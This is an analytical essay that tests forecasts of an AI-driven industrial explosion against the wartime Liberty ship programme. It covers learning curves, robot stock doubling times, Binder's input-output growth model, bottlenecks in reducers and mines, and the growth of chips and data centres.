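For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the stock of robots would take to double with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour. In one method, they note that US manufacturers hold physical capital worth about twice the value they add in a year, so if all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. This calculation ignores human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of production, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories around the clock would more than offset the omission. Better management by AI might then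 cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, to a year or less.

The other method estimates how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But at that pace, manufacturers would have to build new factories within weeks and recover their cost almost immediately. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years. Removing the cost of human cognitive labour lowers it to about a year.

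Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the payback method, and their appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years". Their only historical support for the initial speed is that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Arguments about AI-driven industrial growth use learning curves to estimate how quickly growth would accelerate. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same resources produce twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. How soon that happens depends on how many times production must double before the cost halves.

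| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Equivalent fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

*Source: Davidson and Hadshar. The last column is a conversion. The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and chips count doublings of cumulative research spending, not of units produced.*

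Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double 1 to 5 times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years if every doubling took a year.

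Their range is somewhat optimistic. The figures for chemicals, energy and agriculture all extend to 10 doublings, and the robot figure comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that does not provide the raw data. Liberty ships would fall inside the range if only labour mattered. At the three yards compared earlier, which had learning rates of 14 to 20%, hours per ship halved about every three to five doublings of cumulative output. But Forethought's argument depends on cost, and Calship's price fell by only about 4% per doubling, so it would have needed 17 doublings to halve. Suppliers of steel and machinery might also improve in a fully automated economy, but if they did not, growth would hardly accelerate.

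Davidson and Hadshar estimate how short the doubling time could become by extending the learning curves to 100 trillion humanoid robots, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. That is a billion times the number ever built, or about 30 doublings. At that point, the robot stock doubles every few days in their cautious calculation and every few hours in their median one. They settle on days or weeks as the limit, partly because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Calship's record, by contrast, covers just over eight doublings in the cumulative output of one product. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that a single type of equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

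### An economy that copies itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also leaves out learning curves. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast the economy could reproduce itself if machines did all the work using today's methods. He uses US input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and data on the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

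The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. American war planners later funded it to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms. Binder therefore owes his method partly to military planning, but he doesn't use wartime growth as a precedent.

The technical series behind the article, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, sets out the calculation. When an economy reinvests everything it makes, its output must cover the inputs it uses up, the equipment that wears out and the new equipment it needs to grow:

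*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *A* gives the inputs that each dollar of output uses up, *D* the equipment it wears out and *K* the equipment it requires. The task is to find the mix of industries that maximizes the growth rate, *g*. Suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents in inputs and worn-out equipment and requires a dollar of capital. The other 50 cents can go into new capital, so *g* is 0.5 a year and output doubles every 1.4 years.

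Each industry also needs robots and computer chips to replace its workers. The series then allows for costlier mining and energy, construction delays, and people consuming part of the output.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Doubling time of output, plants running as now | Doubling time of output, plants running round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips at estimated cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
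| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction and equipment delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

*Source: *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with growth rates converted to doubling times.*

The series refers to the war only in the round-the-clock column, where it calls this level of use "emergency" and likens it to wartime mobilisation. The figures come from modern surveys of plant capacity, so the comparison does not affect the calculation.

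Today's economy could not grow this fast immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery. Machinery is about 1% of current output but would be 17% of the fastest-growing mix. In Binder's separate model of the transition, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. This is close to the upper part of Denain and Rivière's projection, which uses an entirely different method.

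The most important assumption is full automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That works only if people can move quickly into the remaining jobs. Wartime shipyards absorbed more than a million recruits, but some stood idle because there were too few foremen.

Binder also holds production methods at their 2017 level, so productivity in his model does not rise with experience. If automated factories improved as the Liberty yards did, output would grow faster than he calculates. But he also assumes that new factories work as well as established ones as soon as they are ready, which was not true of the Liberty yards.

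## How far does the record carry over to robots, factories and data centres?

The Liberty ship record is most useful for the first few years of an AI-driven expansion, when people would still be building the factories and waiting for parts. It is a poor guide to the period after that, because robots, unlike ships, might build the factories that make them.

### Converting the learning rate

Searle found that labour hours per ship fell by 12 to 24% with each doubling of a yard's cumulative output. Forethought instead counts how many doublings it takes to halve the cost. If *L* is the learning rate, the number of doublings *k* satisfies (1 − *L*)^*k* = ½, so

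*k* = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *L*)

At 12% this gives 5.4 doublings (0.693 ÷ 0.128), and at 24% it gives 2.5 (0.693 ÷ 0.274). Forethought's range is 1 to 5, so the shipyard figures extend from around the middle of that range to just past its slow end.

The choice of rate makes a large difference over the billionfold increase in robots that Davidson and Hadshar consider. Suppose the stock of robots initially takes a year to double, and this doubling time halves whenever the cost of a robot halves.

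| Learning curve | Doublings needed to halve cost | Years for the robot stock to grow a billionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, fast end | 1 | 2 |
| Liberty labour hours, 24% | 2.5 | 5 |
| Forethought, slow end | 5 | 10 |
| Liberty labour hours, 12% | 5.4 | 11 |
| Calship's price, about 4% | 17 | 23.5 |
| No learning | never | 30 |

*The last column works in steps: the first* k *doublings take a year each, the next* k *take six months each, and so on.*

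The rates in the labour-hour rows are probably too fast, because Calship's non-labour costs did not fall along with its labour hours. But the rate in the price row may be too slow, since prices included wartime inflation and the cost of materials from industries that nobody had automated.

### Would AI steepen the curve?

All these rates come from human workers and managers. In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, one reader argued that a superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings to halve a cost, since it would learn faster and need fewer experiments. One of the paper's authors expected a single large gain instead. Suppose AI learns ten times as much as people do from each robot built. Then the learning curve becomes

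cost = constant × (10*Z*)^(−*b*) = 10^(−*b*) × constant × *Z*^(−*b*)

where *Z* is cumulative output. The factor 10^(−*b*) lowers the cost once, and after that each doubling brings the same percentage fall as before. With Calship's *b* of 0.22, the one-time drop is 40%.

The author also thought it odd that a permanently steeper curve would require AI's advantage over people to keep growing. To double *b*, for example, AI would have to learn 10 times as much per unit as people by the tenth unit and a million times as much by the millionth.

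The reader replied that such extreme ratios do occur. Modern engineers can design a rope bridge that holds on the first try, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author then conceded that people might reach a plateau that superintelligence would pass, or that AI might find much better ways of developing technology and learn 10,000 times as much per unit. If an advantage that large arrived gradually, it would look like a steeper curve.

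The reader had also predicted that car companies would have different slopes. Shipyards that built a single design offer a partial test. Their slopes did differ, with Richmond No. 2 learning faster than Calship and Oregon. But the author had allowed for temporary differences, and the six doublings compared are too few to rule those out. The yards also had different equipment, so their records can't settle the disagreement.

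### Learning tied to one product

A learning curve describes one product, but an industrial explosion would involve thousands of products that keep changing. American manufacturers changed their products abruptly during the Second World War. The economic historian Alexander Field calculates in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. The fall was steeper during the war, at 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*.

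To explain how this could happen while ships and aircraft each took fewer and fewer hours, Field imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. The cost of a B-24 falls as the factory gains experience. Then production stops, workers install new machine tools, and the larger B-29 starts at a much higher cost, which also falls. Costs fall in almost every month, yet the factory may be no more efficient at the end than at the start. B-29s cost about three times as much as B-24s on average, so any judgement about the factory's efficiency depends on whether one B-29 was worth three B-24s. No market price could settle that, because the government was the only buyer.

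Field's main estimate of productivity growth subtracts 0.7 times the growth of labour and 0.3 times the growth of capital from the growth of output. He puts capital growth at 6.75% a year, partly because he includes plants that the government built, and this lowers his estimate by two percentage points. If usable capital had grown by only about 2% a year, the estimated decline in productivity would disappear. This sensitivity is a real weakness, since much wartime equipment was too specialised for peacetime work. Field thinks his figures more likely understate capital, because the stock was getting younger and held more short-lived equipment. He also finds that labour productivity hardly grew between 1941 and 1948, a result that doesn't depend on his capital figures.

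The economist Robert Gordon disagrees with Field and holds that mobilisation laid the foundations for post-war growth, a view Field describes in *The Impact of World War II* (2017). Gordon was still sceptical of Field's conclusions in 2025. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, finds Field's argument persuasive and calls the mass production of Liberty ships the "canonical example" of wartime methods that were not useful afterwards. That is right for the United States, but Japanese shipbuilders later adopted the American large-block method.

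Robot makers would keep more of what they learned if each new model resembled the last. But converting car plants to make robots would be the kind of switch that Field describes, and output can collapse before it recovers. Rockoff cites an example from Field's book: when Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A, its production fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. Rockoff still finds the war encouraging. He argues that if the wartime conversion took hard work and a lot of money rather than a miracle, the country could do something similar again, this time for renewable energy.

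### Growth from almost nothing

Liberty ship deliveries grew 271-fold between 1941 and 1942, from 2 to 542. The next year they grew 2.4-fold, which is between the wartime growth rates Denain and Rivière give for Soviet tanks (1.9-fold) and American fighters (2.8-fold).

The 271-fold increase in deliveries from 1941 to 1942 is almost meaningless, because the yards delivered only two ships in 1941, one of them on 30 December. If that ship had been two days late, the multiplier would have doubled to 543. Annual deliveries also rose by more ships in 1943 (753) than in 1942 (540), even though the multiplier fell to about 2.4.

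Humanoid robots are now at a similar stage. If their yearly output kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider this extrapolation much more speculative than their others. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because customers already buy these for inspection and security work. Manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and yearly output was doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms, an established product with sales of about 570,000 a year, takes about eight years to double.

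### Ships did not build shipyards

A shipyard's output depended on how many ways (the berths where hulls were built) it had and how long each hull occupied one. Finished ships didn't add ways or shorten that time, except through the experience workers gained by building them. The Maritime Commission paid for the ways, other industries supplied the steel and engines, and more than a million recruits came from outside the yards. Once all of a yard's ways were built, it could only raise output by shortening the time per hull, which can't fall to zero.

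Robots could help to build more robots and the factories that make them, whereas extra Liberty ships did not increase the next year's shipbuilding capacity. If each robot helps to make *g* new robots a year, a stock of *R* robots grows to *R* × e^(*gt*) after *t* years, as long as materials, energy and factory space keep up.

That feedback would be weak at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. Scaling up the staffing plan for RoboFab, Agility's humanoid factory, to the same output gives nearly 800,000 operating staff, without allowing for economies of scale. Even that is less than half the number of people who worked in American shipyards in late 1943.

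Robots that replaced only assembly workers would not speed up production much. They would also have to work in construction, mining and component factories, and manufacturers would first have to make a great many of them. Until then, people would do most of the building, as they did in the 1940s.

The war is also weak evidence about how much an economy can reinvest. In the online discussion, one of Forethought's authors acknowledged that the paper's doubling times assume that all output goes into further growth. Today only about 20% does, and at that rate each doubling of the robot stock would take five times as long. Americans did not have to give up much consumption to build their arsenal. Rockoff points out that real consumer spending was higher in every year of the war than in 1940. Part of the extra output came from people who had been out of work, as unemployment fell from 10.9% in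 May 1940 to 1.5% in August 1945. An economy with few idle workers would have to give up more consumption, at least until robots could replace the missing labour.

### Factories and gears

Admiral Vickery put the time to build a new shipyard at about a year. Denain and Rivière give 10 to 12 months as the usual time to build a factory in China and 6 to 9 months as the fastest, citing Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing factory is quicker. Ford switched its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

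These times are not quite comparable. Vickery meant the time until a yard worked well, whereas the Shanghai figure ends with trial production. A shipyard could also start building ships before it was finished, and the first yard laid a keel less than four months after Roosevelt announced the American programme. Early ships took far more labour because of this time-to-build delay, but the yards still delivered them. A robot factory has to install and test precision equipment before it can make much, so its delay would probably reduce output rather than make it more expensive. For this reason, Denain and Rivière count the three years after a surge in demand as only about two years of full-speed humanoid production.

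A shortage of steel held back some of the Liberty yards in 1942. The nearest equivalent to steel for humanoid robots is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 robots if no other industry gets any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

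Reducer suppliers can expand, since their parts don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. Other parts would then become scarce, as engines did for the shipyards. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids, and those of servo motors for about 4.5 million.

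Raw materials have longer lead times. Another reader of Forethought's paper objected that a mine typically takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a workable plan, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. One author replied that a three-year construction time doesn't limit growth to one doubling every three years, because if the number of robots doubles every year, builders can make each new round of mines eight times as large as the last. The arithmetic is correct, but investors would have to pay for eight times the current capacity three years before anyone needs it, a risk the government took during the war.

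### From a prototype to 100 million robots

Factory times and parts supplies matter only once somebody has a robot worth making. Cotra and Lee disagree about how near that is in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks today's humanoids are nowhere close. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years after a prototype can match a human body before there are 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. If so, the humanoids that factories already produce could become useful almost as soon as AI improves enough.

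Lee's estimate is less sceptical than it sounds, because it still requires fast growth for 10 to 20 years. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million in that time takes about 13 doublings of the stock, or one every 9 to 18 months. American fighter production doubled about every eight months during the war, but only for a few years.

Lee accepts that costs follow a predictable learning curve once large-scale production has begun. He worries more about repairs, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week isn't worth buying. Breakdowns would also slow growth in the number of robots. If a million robots all wore out within a year, manufacturers would have to build two million, not one million, to double the number in use. The Liberty programme could tolerate ships with short lives and cracked hulls because the emergency was temporary, but a self-reproducing industry has to keep replacing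 machines as they wear out.

Another disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers haven't written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Kaiser's yards got around a similar problem with detailed drawings and small, teachable jobs, but chipmaking may be harder to write down than welding. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out much of the rest by trial and error.

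### Chips and data centres

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Liberty ship deliveries grew at almost the same rate from 1942 to 1943, but the growth in computing power has lasted longer. Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew even faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold.

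The figures for Liberty ships and chip sales measure different kinds of growth. A Liberty ship built in 1943 carried no more than one built in 1942, so the yards could only increase output by building more ships. Chip sales also grow because each chip gets better. The gains are even larger for particular uses. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Learning curves for a fixed design don't include these improvements.

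Power equipment takes longer to arrive than the chips it powers. Large transformers take 128 weeks on average from order to delivery, while a data centre building takes about two years (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*). If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be more than nine times higher by the time a transformer ordered today arrives. Electricity use will grow less because newer chips do more computing per watt, but developers still have to order power equipment long before they know what they will need. Chevron, for example, ordered seven gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity.

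Mercer (2026) estimates in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* that new grid infrastructure can take 5 to 15 years. Developers also face shortages of skilled workers and opposition from local residents (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). Up to half of the capacity planned for 2026 could be late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). These delays have not stopped the biggest projects from growing. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

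Chips resemble Liberty ships more closely than data centres do. Factories make huge numbers of chips to one design, although a new design soon replaces it. Large data centres are few, and several companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, have been involved in the record-holding sites, so no single builder gets much practice. Calship cut its labour hours per ship by 73%, but it took more than eight doublings of cumulative output to do so. A company that built eight large data centres would get only three doublings, which at Calship's learning rate would cut labour hours per site by 36%. It could do better by building a smaller unit, such as a server hall or a cooling system, hundreds of times and assembling each site from those units. The shipyards used prefabricated sections in much the same way, but they had one customer, who chose a single basic design and made 18 yards build it.
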